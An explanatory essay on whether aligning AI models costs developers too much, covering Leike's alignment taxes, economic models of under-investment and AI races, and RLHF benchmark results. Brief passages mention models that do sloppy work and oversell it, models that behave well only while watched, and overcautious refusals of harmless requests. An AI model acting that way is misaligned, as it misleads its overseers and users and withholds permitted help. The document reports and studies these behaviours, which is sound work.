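# Does aligning AI models cost developers too much? The commercial opportunity-cost argument and the evidence

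## What the argument claims

According to the commercial opportunity-cost argument, companies that build AI models might spend too little on aligning them. Aligning a model means making it reliably do what its developers and users intend, without unwanted harmful behaviour. This work costs money and can weaken the product and delay its sale, and much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on people who neither built the model nor paid for it. A company that weighs only its own costs and gains may therefore do less alignment work than would be best for everyone. A second form of the argument is that buyers, given the choice, will pay for the more capable or more compliant model, whether or not it is well aligned.

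Developers make a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. The resulting model knows a lot, but it makes an awkward product because continuing a text is a different task from helping someone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, notes that the two aims "only partially align".

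Alignment training narrows the gap. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt and mark the ones they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjusts the main model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The same procedure can make a model more helpful and teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Buyers may value the helpfulness far more than the refusals, and much of the dispute is about that difference.

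### Leike's three taxes

The alignment tax is the extra cost of an aligned model compared with an otherwise similar unaligned one. In the worst case, the tax is so high that a developer must either deploy an unaligned system or get no benefit from AI. *Alignment tax*, a reference entry on the AI safety forum LessWrong, considers a lower tax more likely. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, split the cost into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a blog post published by January 2023.

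A performance tax is the capability a model loses through alignment. If a pretrained model scores Z on a task and the aligned version scores lower, the difference is the tax on that task. Leike prefers to measure the tax as the extra inference compute (the computing power used to run a trained model) that the aligned model needs to score Z again. If it can do so only by writing two answers to every question and submitting the better one, it uses twice the compute, so the tax is 100%. If it needs the best of four answers, but only on a tenth of all tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%. Counting as in the first example gives 30%, because the model would have written one of the four answers anyway. The tax can also be negative, meaning that alignment work makes the model worth more to buyers.

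The development tax covers researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who rate answers. Leike made a "pretty rough" guess that InstructGPT, OpenAI's aligned version of GPT-3, had cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3 itself. He thought most of this cost depended little on the model's size, so aligning a model ten times larger would have taken a similar effort.

The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned well enough to release. RLHF takes long because its steps come one after another. The developer collects prompts and sample answers, trains on the samples, collects comparisons, trains reward models, runs the reinforcement learning and has people evaluate the result, usually with some debugging along the way. This took about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could reuse enough code and data to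 do it in three. He did not expect the same methods to keep working, because developers will need new ways to evaluate models once they do tasks that people struggle to judge. The figures come from models that have long since been replaced, but the categories still apply.

The argument takes its name from this last tax. An opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative given up, and a company that spends another month aligning a saleable model gives up a month of sales. Leike wrote that "each day of delay incurs a commercial opportunity cost" if customers would pay to use the unaligned model, and that the incentive exists "even in absence of any competition". A company with no rivals still earns nothing from a model that is in the laboratory, gets a lower price for a weaker product, and pays its alignment staff out of its own profits. An agreement among developers to stop racing would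 therefore reduce the pressure against alignment but not remove it.

Leike's condition about willing customers means that the opportunity cost of delay starts only when a model is good enough to sell. It therefore applies only to work done after that point, such as further tests for deception. If nobody would pay for the raw pretrained model, the months spent turning it into something people will buy are ordinary product development, and the developer loses no sales during them. Leike reported that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to pretrained models of similar size.

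Competition adds the risk of losing customers. Leike imagined several companies with equally capable pretrained models, one of which aligns its model more thoroughly and makes it worse at some task as a result. Customers who care about that task then have a reason to move to a rival. He thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, particularly for models that customers reach through a software interface, where switching is easy. His example was DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator that launched with cautious safeguards and was harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and found more users. Leike warned that this was only a correlation, and it is weak evidence because the products also differed in other ways. Stable Diffusion, for instance, was free to download. Bengio and colleagues describe the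 same pressure on release dates, since a developer that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one.

This argument applies to products for sale. Leike argued that a heavy performance tax may be tolerable for AI systems that a company uses in-house to do alignment research, because those systems don't have to compete in a market. If the research would otherwise cost 1% of the budget for a new model, a tax of 1,000% would raise its cost to only 11% of that budget.

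### What customers will pay for

The customer-demand version of the argument generalises from Leike's switching customer, who cares about capability. On this view, buyers want the task done and dislike over-refusal (a model's refusal of a legitimate request), and some also want help with requests that are not legitimate. The opposing claim is that customers want aligned models and will pay for them, because a business cannot build on a model that ignores instructions or makes things up in front of clients. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, the developer best known for its focus on safety, had found that this focus helped it win business from large companies. Both claims can be true of different customers, since a developer may sell subscriptions to both a hospital and a person trying to write malware.

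Disagreement about buyers leads to three main positions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the *International AI Safety Report* both support the view that the market provides too little alignment. Others hold that the market does supply alignment, because companies that ignore what customers want tend to lose to companies that don't. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) examines when competition has this effect even if individual providers can't be relied on. An intermediate view is that the market supplies only the alignment that customers notice. On this view, a company will quickly fix a chatbot that insults people but has less reason to fix one that behaves well only while someone is watching.

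In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei grants that the science of steering models "can have some commercial benefits". But he expects the race between companies to make it increasingly hard to focus on what he calls autonomy risks, meaning AI systems that act destructively on their own, and he writes that "the only solution is legislation". Anthropic publishes long safety documents with each model, and Amodei says the company could have put that effort into gaining a commercial advantage instead, which is an opportunity cost. He adds that the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons make the models more expensive to run, so any company could save money by removing them. He fears a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by cutting the safeguard whatever the others do, although all would be better off if none did.

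As the head of a company in the race, Amodei has direct knowledge of these pressures and an interest in how people judge his response to them. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* objects that he treats the race as outside anyone's control when leaders like him choose to run it. The objection has some force, because Amodei also says that a credible danger is enough for Anthropic to pay "quite significant costs". Executives can decide to spend more than profit alone would justify, though it is unclear how long their investors and rivals will let them.

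Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) provides a useful example for the view that markets reward only visible alignment. It describes models that do sloppy work and then oversell it, and its author suspects that this is more common on tasks that are very difficult or whose results are hard to check. A customer who cannot check the work is unlikely to complain about it or to pay more for a model without this fault.

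### The developer's decision

A simple rule puts these claims in one place. A developer that cares only about profit will carry out a piece of alignment work if

*G* + *sH* > *C* + *P* + *dm*

where

- *G* is the revenue the work adds;
- *H* is the harm it averts, counted as the size of the damage times its probability;
- *s* is the share of *H* that the developer would have borne itself;
- *C* is the development cost;
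- *P* is the cost of lost performance;
- *d* is the number of days of delay, and *m* the profit lost per day.

The right-hand side is Leike's three taxes expressed in money. The customer-demand version of the argument amounts to the claim that *G* is small and *P* is large, and the opposite version amounts to the claim that *G* is large and *P* is small.

In an invented example of how the rule applies, the work prevents $1 billion of harm, the developer would have borne a tenth of that harm, and each day of delay costs $5 million.

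| | 30 days of delay | 25 days of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost, *C* | 20 | 20 |
| Lost performance, *P* | 30 | 30 |
| Delay, *dm* | 150 | 125 |
| Total cost | 200 | 175 |
| Added revenue, *G* | 80 | 80 |
| Developer's share of averted harm, *sH* | 100 | 100 |
| Total private gain | 180 | 180 |
| Decision | decline | accept |

With a 30-day delay, the developer would pay 200 to gain 180, so it declines, even though the gain to everyone is 1,080 (80 plus 1,000), more than five times the cost. The developer would break even with a 26-day delay and would accept a 25-day one. Courts or regulators could bring the 30-day project to break-even by raising the developer's share of the harm from 10% to 12%.

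The 900 that the developer leaves out of its sum is an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction. The developer therefore under-invests, meaning it spends less on alignment than would be best if everyone's costs and benefits were counted. Bengio and colleagues class this as a market failure and give reasons to expect *s* to be low. Companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many harms from AI fall on third parties, as when someone uses a model to make sexual images of a person without consent. It is also unclear how existing liability law applies when responsibility is spread over the model's developer, the firms that build applications on it, and the user. Finally, a company cannot lose more than it owns, so once a catastrophe is large enough to cost the company everything, *s* falls as *H* rises.

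The developer also does not receive all of the benefit. *G* includes only what the company can charge for. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a model that leaves out catastrophic risks to show how a provider may under-invest because it is not fully paid for the value its safety work creates. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) finds that market prices partly restrain misaligned AI, but that investors treat the probability of a shared loss as something they cannot influence.

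A developer that accepts a project can still invest too little. Suppose that after the 25-day project, ten more days of testing would cost 50 in lost profit and avert a further 300 in harm. The developer's share of that benefit is only 30, so it stops testing, even though society would gain more than the testing costs. Here alignment has a cost, the original project costs the developer no more than it gains, and the spending is still too low for society. These three claims are separate, but evidence on one is often used as if it settled another.

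The figure of 1,080 makes the social case look more one-sided than it is, because it leaves out what users lose by waiting. In the 30-day case, society is ahead by 880 before counting that loss. The delay is not worth it if users lose more than about 29 million dollars a day beyond the developer's lost profit. This loss could easily matter for a model that speeds up medical research. On the other hand, if a rival makes the sales that the delayed company misses, the profit moves to the rival and society does not lose it. Any part of *G* that the developer wins from a competitor is also a transfer.

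Market growth makes each day of delay more expensive. The *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a document from an international meeting on AI safety research in May 2026, reports that revenues from the most advanced models had grown by over 400% in a year. But if *G*, *H* and *P* grow in proportion to the cost of delay, the balance between them and that cost stays the same. The development cost matters less as the market grows, since by Leike's account it hardly depends on the model's size. The balance would change if customers who left during a delay never came back, because each day of delay would then cost far more than a day's profit.

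### What would count as evidence

Direct evidence on the whole argument is scarce. At the start of 2025 there were no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. The case for under-investment rested on economic theory and on other industries, such as early commercial aviation, where airlines with thin profit margins sometimes skimped on safety. A year later Bengio and colleagues noted that several leading developers had voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence of their long-term effectiveness was limited. The steps in the argument are easier to test one at a time.

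The claim that alignment weakens a model is the easiest to test. Researchers can take one pretrained model, align one copy of it, and give both copies the same tasks and the same inference compute. A lower score for the aligned copy is evidence that alignment weakens the model, while an equal or higher score is evidence against this, at least on those tasks. Development cost can be calculated from staff and computing bills, but alignment always costs something, so the existence of a cost proves little by itself.

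Delay is harder to attribute to alignment, because models ship late for many reasons. Evidence for this link would be a case where a developer had a model ready to sell but held it back for the sake of alignment, along with an estimate of the sales it missed. A launch delayed by a lack of chips is irrelevant. If developers can do the alignment work during other preparations, *d* is close to zero, and if customers wait and buy later, *m* is smaller than it looks.

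The ideal test of customer demand would offer people two models that differ only in alignment, at stated prices. The story of DALL·E 2 falls well short of this, as does any comparison of market shares between products that differ in many other ways. Buyers leaving after a model becomes more cautious would support the customer-demand version of the argument, while buyers paying more for better-behaved models would support the opposite claim. Researchers could test whether the market supplies alignment in general or only the visible part by checking whether faults that buyers cannot easily see decline as fast as the faults they complain about.

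To estimate the developer's share of the harm, one can compare what it loses through court awards, fines, insurance premiums and cancelled contracts with estimates of the total damage. If developers routinely paid for most of the harm their models cause, the argument would lose its main support, however high the alignment tax. Many uncompensated victims would be evidence for the argument.

The hardest claim to establish is that developers spend less on alignment than would be best for society. It is true if the next million dollars would avert more than a million dollars of harm, and the size of the current budget does not settle that. Even a small budget may be enough if cheap measures work. When a developer asks for laws that would bind its rivals too, as Amodei does, this is some evidence that it would do more if others had to, although it may also favour rules that its competitors would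 find harder to meet. For the largest risks, *H* is a forecast, and informed people's forecasts differ by orders of magnitude. Someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely can accept the rest of the argument and still deny that developers spend too little.

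## What economic models predict

Economists have modelled the developer's choice in two very different settings. In one, an AI model sometimes gives a customer bad advice, and the business that used it pays for the damage and carries on. In the other, developers race to build an extremely powerful system, and a catastrophe caused by any one would ruin them all. Most of this work uses the term "safety", which covers alignment and other precautions.

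### Ordinary accidents

In Tsoy's model, published in October 2026, one developer sells access to its AI model to several competing businesses. Tsoy's example is travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller unqualified legal advice about a cancellation, the agency loses some of its reputation or pays a fine. The developer loses nothing directly. It invests in safety only because agencies will pay more for a safer model. In the decision rule, its whole gain is therefore *G*, and *s* is zero.

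The developer first decides how much safety data to collect. It then negotiates a fee with each buyer separately, and the two split the gain from the deal according to their bargaining power. Next, each buyer decides whether to collect more safety data of its own. Finally, the buyers compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

Accidents become rarer as safety data grows, with diminishing returns. A buyer's cost for each unit it sells is

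*a* + *b*/*x*ᵝ

where

- *a* is the cost that would remain after perfect training;
- *b* is the size of the avoidable accident cost;
- *x* is the effective amount of safety data;
- *β* is how quickly more data reduces the cost.

The buyer's own data counts in full towards *x*. The developer's data counts for less because it is less specific to the buyer's business, but it serves every buyer at once.

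Suppose *β* is 1, so doubling the data halves the avoidable cost. If each data point costs *λ* and the buyer's profit falls by *A* for each unit increase in its costs, the buyer wants to minimize *Ab*/*x* + *λx*. The best amount of data is then the square root of *Ab*/*λ*. If this is 100, the buyer adds 40 when the developer has already supplied the equivalent of 60, and nothing when the developer has supplied 120.

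Competition makes the buyers invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. An agency that cuts its accident costs can sell more, but it takes some of those sales from other agencies, so the industry gains less than the agency does. Under Tsoy's formulas, if five competing buyers with moderately similar products (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1) would each choose 100 units of safety data, they would each choose only about 65 to maximise joint profit. The best amount for companies and consumers together is about 104, before counting any harm that accidents do to consumers directly. If the products were much more similar, competing buyers would choose more than is best for both groups.

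The developer may still invest too little in safety data because of how fees are set. Buyers would gain by jointly paying the developer for more data, but each negotiates alone, after the developer has spent the money. Suppose the developer charges a flat subscription, has the same bargaining power as each buyer, and must quadruple its data to make that data twice as useful to them. As long as the buyers still collect some data themselves, the developer collects only a quarter of the amount that would be best for the industry.

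Travellers might never notice if the developer under-invests in safety, because the agencies make up the difference and the chatbots end up just as safe. The industry pays more, though, since every agency collects data that the developer could have collected once. Safety can suffer when the buyers add nothing and rely on the developer. Even then, the developer will not necessarily under-invest, because fierce competition makes buyers willing to pay more for a safer model.

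Two of Tsoy's extensions have counterintuitive results. If a regulator moves part of the existing liability from buyers to the developer, safety investment doesn't change, because the developer recovers the cost through higher fees. If several developers compete and buyers face switching costs, fees fall but safety investment stays about the same.

All of these results are about everyday accidents, not catastrophes. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety spending never makes the AI model less useful, on the grounds that companies have already chosen the most profitable balance between safety and usefulness, and more data only helps them hit it more accurately. The cost of lost performance in the decision rule, *P*, is therefore zero for any additional spending. Tsoy's economic model also has no cost of delay. It shows that a developer can under-invest even without these two costs, but not how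 much they would add to the problem.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a similar chain in which a developer builds a general-purpose model and a specialist adapts it to a particular field. The two agree on how to share the revenue before either invests. In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to the safety of the finished product, and each party's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

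The table shows this version of the model with revenue split equally and the other constants set to 1. A floor is a legal minimum level of safety.

| | No rule | Floor of 0.40 for the specialist only | Floors of 0.50 for the developer and 1.00 for the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety added by the developer | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Safety added by the specialist | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Safety of the finished product | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
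| Developer's profit | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

If a safety floor of 0.40 applies only to the specialist, the developer can stop investing, because the specialist has to reach 0.40 anyway to sell. The developer loses a little revenue but saves all of its costs. The specialist does more work for less profit, and the product is 20% less safe than without the rule. A floor at or above the unregulated level of 0.50 cannot backfire this way.

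Suitable floors for both parties can make everyone better off. In the last column, safety doubles and both parties' profits rise by a third. They could not achieve this through a promise alone, because the specialist moves last and would profit by doing less than it had agreed to. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies openly call for regulation.

Tsoy finds no such backfiring, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's quadratic costs and simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. Tsoy's buyers aim for a total of 100 and make up whatever the developer leaves out, so a rule that requires 80 changes nothing. The specialist in the earlier model, if free to choose, adds 0.25 whatever the developer has done. A developer that contributed nothing would then have only a share in a much less safe and less valuable product, and the weak rule removes that deterrent.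 Tsoy's developer also negotiates its fee after investing, so buyers can pay it less if it has left more of the work to them. Whether a weak rule backfires may therefore depend on when the parties settle their contracts, but neither paper tests this on real contracts.

### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the basic model used in the literature on AI races. In this model, several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, describes a team's capability as the speed at which it could develop the technology with no precautions. Each team chooses a level of safety, and more safety slows it down. The fastest team wins, and there may be a disaster if it has been careless.

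In the model, how much a team will risk depends on enmity, *e*, which measures how much the team minds losing. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, a safe victory by a rival is worth 1 − *e*, and a disaster is worth 0. When *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins safely, so they have no reason to cut corners. When *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, so a precaution that makes a team lose the race is worth nothing to it. The abstract of *Racing to the precipice* reports that more teams and more enmity can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. It also reports the surprising result that the danger rises when teams know more about each other.

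The model assumes that safety slows a team down. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) states that a weaker condition is enough for a race to the bottom. Spending on responsible development need only add less speed than the same money would add elsewhere, even if it adds some. For the commercial argument, this means that alignment work that improves a product can still lose out to an investment that improves it more.

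*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) includes this competition for money in its model. Companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. When more companies share the same total resources, the industry puts more of them into speed, and the risk of disaster from AGI rises. Above a critical market size, companies race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. This can be rational because a company that stays out is still exposed to the risks its rivals take. In some cases in the model, mergers or limits on resources make society better off, although economists usually expect less competition to do the opposite.

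### When fear of catastrophe is enough

AI companies have a selfish reason to slow down if a catastrophe would destroy them too. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh ask when that reason is strong enough to slow them without government intervention. In their model, two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than a company at full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced company's capability stays at or below the level safety research can handle. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both companies' profits. Each company's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

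Fudenberg and Koh compare two sets of strategies, racing and pacing. In racing, both companies always go at full speed. In pacing, a leader that isn't too far ahead of safety research waits for its rival, and the two then advance together no faster than that research. Which one is an equilibrium, meaning that neither company would gain by changing its own strategy, depends on the disaster rate.

- At a low rate, only racing is an equilibrium.
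- At an intermediate rate, both racing and pacing are.
- At a high rate, only pacing is.

To illustrate the boundaries, suppose that a company at full speed adds 2 to the growth rate of its own profit and takes 1 from its rival's, and that safety research moves at half of full speed. Each company's profit then grows at a rate of 1 if both race and 0.5 if both keep to the pace of safety research, so racing together adds 0.5 to each company's growth rate. If the disaster rate is constant above the safety level and lower than 0.5, both companies prefer to race even when they could trust each other completely.

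The upper boundary is a disaster rate of 1, above which racing is no longer an equilibrium. A leader whose rival will race regardless can avoid the danger for a while by slowing to the pace of safety research. It then gives up 1, half of the 2 that its own progress adds, so slowing down is worthwhile once the disaster rate exceeds 1.

Between 0.5 and 1, each company will slow down if it expects the other to slow down, and race if it expects the other to race. Both would be better off if both slowed down, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced. Even this small loss is enough to make a profit-maximising company keep racing. The width of this range depends on how much each company's progress hurts the other, and the range almost disappears in a market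 where rivals barely take sales from each other.

Faster safety research favours pacing, because companies then give up less growth by waiting for it. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because if rivals can see a new model only after its release, a company can build up a lead before they respond. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing may last only if the delay before rivals see new models is short. If the risk is high enough, pacing can last however long the delay is, but a race is also always possible when progress is hidden.

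In the model, any risk above zero, however low, makes a disaster certain if companies race for long enough, because they move further and further ahead of safety research. They accept this because they value early profits more than distant ones. The model also leaves out everyone else's losses. Pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies took some of these losses into account, and harder if their shareholders stood to lose less than everything.

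### How much slower would a common rule be?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of a race between three companies. The model, from November 2026, covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, while the share for safety research stays at 5%. Safety knowledge builds up each month, so a slower company knows more when it reaches the most dangerous stages, but it also spends longer at each stage, which adds some risk.

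| | Compute used for capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule is the research share that would be most profitable for the three companies together. They would accept another month of delay if it cut the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. For a racing company, each month saved is worth 2.75 points, made up of the same 0.25 from discounting and 2.5 from better odds of winning the commercial prize. The company also bears only a third of the loss its speed causes, because a catastrophe would wipe out the other two companies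 as well. So it slows down only if a month's delay cuts the hazard by at least three times 2.75, or about 8.3 points.

In the model, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12% if the prize didn't depend on speed, or to 33% if each company instead counted the full loss that its speed causes all three. When a single company cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the others slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to just 57%. This supports the claim that a developer cannot do much good by slowing down alone.

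Requiring companies to put more compute into safety still leaves a high risk of catastrophe if they keep racing. When every company must put 25% of its compute into safety, racing companies raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75.0% to 53.6%. If the companies coordinate, with the same safety share, the probability is 4.1%. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The audits could lower risk by increasing safety effort, but in the model they don't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

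These inputs are illustrative, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would put half their compute into research. The model's results, the 69 months and the 6%, depend on a long extrapolation. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so by month 69 it has grown almost 3,000-fold, and 0.06% of it is more than the companies had in total at the start.

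The results also depend on the assumed level of danger. If the probability of catastrophe in a race is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the prize accounts for slightly less than half of the gap on average, compared with about two-thirds in the main case. If the probability is below about 12%, the companies don't choose the 50% share, however strong the contest is. Gan mentions surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the probability of catastrophe at 5–10%, but those answers don't assume a full-speed takeoff, which would make catastrophe more likely.

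The model's biggest gap for the opportunity-cost argument is that it assumes companies earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period, so lost sales don't affect the result.

### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They analysed the choices of 338 participants recruited online, each playing a company competing against one other. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental currency, and the two players shared the prize if they tied.

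Unsafe choices put only the player who made them at risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Two players who always chose the safe option would each keep 50 units for certain. If they always chose the unsafe option in the 90% group, each would have a 10% chance of keeping anything.

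The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90% chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate test of each person's attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Participants in every group often chose unsafe development.

In unplanned analyses, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. For players who were level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of choosing the unsafe option next were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after an unsafe move by the opponent as after a safe one.

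The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen the safe option, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to the unsafe one, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimates suggest the opposite, with those further ahead more likely to repeat it. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that these are associations, since each choice depends on the whole history of the game.

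The copying fits Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where a company's best choice depends on what it expects from its rival. But every participant had a competitor, so the experiment cannot show that competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. It also left out harm to other people, which is central to the case for under-investment. Online volunteers playing for small sums may also decide differently from company boards, which can take months over a decision and consult lawyers.

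### Where the models part ways

Much of the difference between the models' predictions comes from how large a reward they assume for being first. In Tsoy's model, developers earn fees for a useful product but get no prize for arriving early, so adding rivals hardly changes their safety investment. In Gan's model, developers move fast mostly because of the prize. Halving the strength of the contest lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, and doubling it raises the probability to 81%. Nobody has measured the size of this reward in the real market. It depends partly on how easily customers can change supplier. When switching is easy, a developer that delays loses more customers now but can win them back later, which makes a rival's early lead less valuable.

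The models also have opposite implications for openness. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams choose their level of safety once, and knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can watch each other and respond, so openness lets each hold back without fear that a rival will secretly rush ahead. Real developers make many decisions over several years, which is closer to the second model, but they hide much of their progress.

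Two of the race models cannot show whether alignment budgets are too small, because the companies in them don't choose a budget. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances on its own at no cost to either company, and in Gan's model, it gets a fixed share of compute. Both models are about pace, and a developer could spend generously on alignment and still go too fast.

An economic model's conclusions may follow from its assumptions, but that does not show that the assumptions hold for a particular company. Tsoy assumes that extra safety work does not make an AI model less useful, while Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume that safety always slows development. If training experiments showed that alignment leaves an AI model just as capable, a developer would have less reason to skimp on alignment training, but it could still gain by cutting the months of testing that follow.

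## How much capability alignment training costs in experiments

Researchers usually measure a performance tax by testing a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions, before and after alignment training. The tax is the number of points the score falls.

The measured loss of capability depends on the starting model. Some experiments start from a raw pretrained model and measure the full effect of alignment. Others start from a chat model that its developer has already aligned, so they measure only the loss from a second round. Outsiders rarely have the unaligned version of a commercial model. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares the capability lost to safety across languages in four models of 27 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In place of unaligned models, it uses copies of the aligned ones, edited to remove an internal signal associated with refusal.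 These copies still carry the other effects of alignment training, so the comparison can show the capability lost to refusal but not the total lost to alignment.

### Why scores fall

A model uses the same parameters for all its skills. Each step of training calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the error on the current examples, and then changes the parameters to reduce that error. If the examples are all about refusing dangerous requests, these changes can damage the model's ability to translate or do arithmetic, because the error doesn't measure those skills. Machine-learning researchers call this loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting.

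Alignment can also make a model overcautious. A model that has learned to refuse questions about how to kill someone may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. Maths tests won't detect this because maths questions don't look dangerous, so researchers have to test for it with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists other possible causes of a fall in measured capability, including training data, training settings and benchmark sensitivity. Developers can fix several of these, so a fall in one experiment may not be inherent to alignment.

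### OpenAI's and Anthropic's early results

The best-known early measurements come from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which reported how RLHF changed GPT-3's benchmark scores. The table shows results for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, using prompts that included a few worked examples. The scales differ between rows.

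| | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The last column shows the results when OpenAI also trained the model to predict the next word in pretraining text during RLHF. This penalised changes that damaged the model's older skills. It removed the loss on SQuADv2 and most of the loss on the other two tests, but it helped less when the prompts had no worked examples. In that setting, RLHF lowered the DROP score from 27.5 to 13.1, and mixing in pretraining text raised it only to 15.2.

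OpenAI also tried a simpler remedy on a smaller model, penalizing it for drifting away from the original GPT-3. Even at 100 times its usual strength, the penalty did not restore the lost scores, and it made the model worse at what RLHF was supposed to teach. Mixing in pretraining text recovered most of the lost performance but doubled the training time for RLHF. The final run for the largest model still used less than 2% of the computing power that had gone into pretraining GPT-3.

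Some scores rose, including the share of true answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people and models to repeat common misconceptions. That share went from 28% for GPT-3 to 71% for the repaired model. People also preferred InstructGPT's answers, a preference that none of these benchmarks measures.

Anthropic reported a more favourable result the same year. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) applied RLHF to models of up to 52 billion parameters and averaged each model's scores on seven benchmarks. Small models scored much worse after the training. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt had no worked examples and stayed level when it had some. Bai, Jones and colleagues answered "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training compromises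 the capabilities of large models. An earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), had also found that modest alignment measures did not compromise large models.

The gain may reflect the models' ease of use more than their capability. If worked examples in the prompt let the raw model catch up, it probably had the skill already. The coding results are consistent with this. RLHF raised the largest coding model's score, but the version without RLHF scored slightly higher still when its prompt included a couple of examples. Bai and colleagues also note that they collected their human feedback using the 52-billion-parameter models, so the data may have suited large models better than small ones.

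The effect of model size is less clear than Anthropic's result suggests. Before the repair, OpenAI's largest model, with 175 billion parameters, lost about 18 points on SQuADv2, while its models with 1.3 and 6 billion parameters lost about 11 and 10. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a description, RLHF raised the scores of Anthropic's larger models but lowered the score of OpenAI's largest from 78.1 to 74.3 until OpenAI mixed in pretraining text. The tax therefore also depends on the training recipe.

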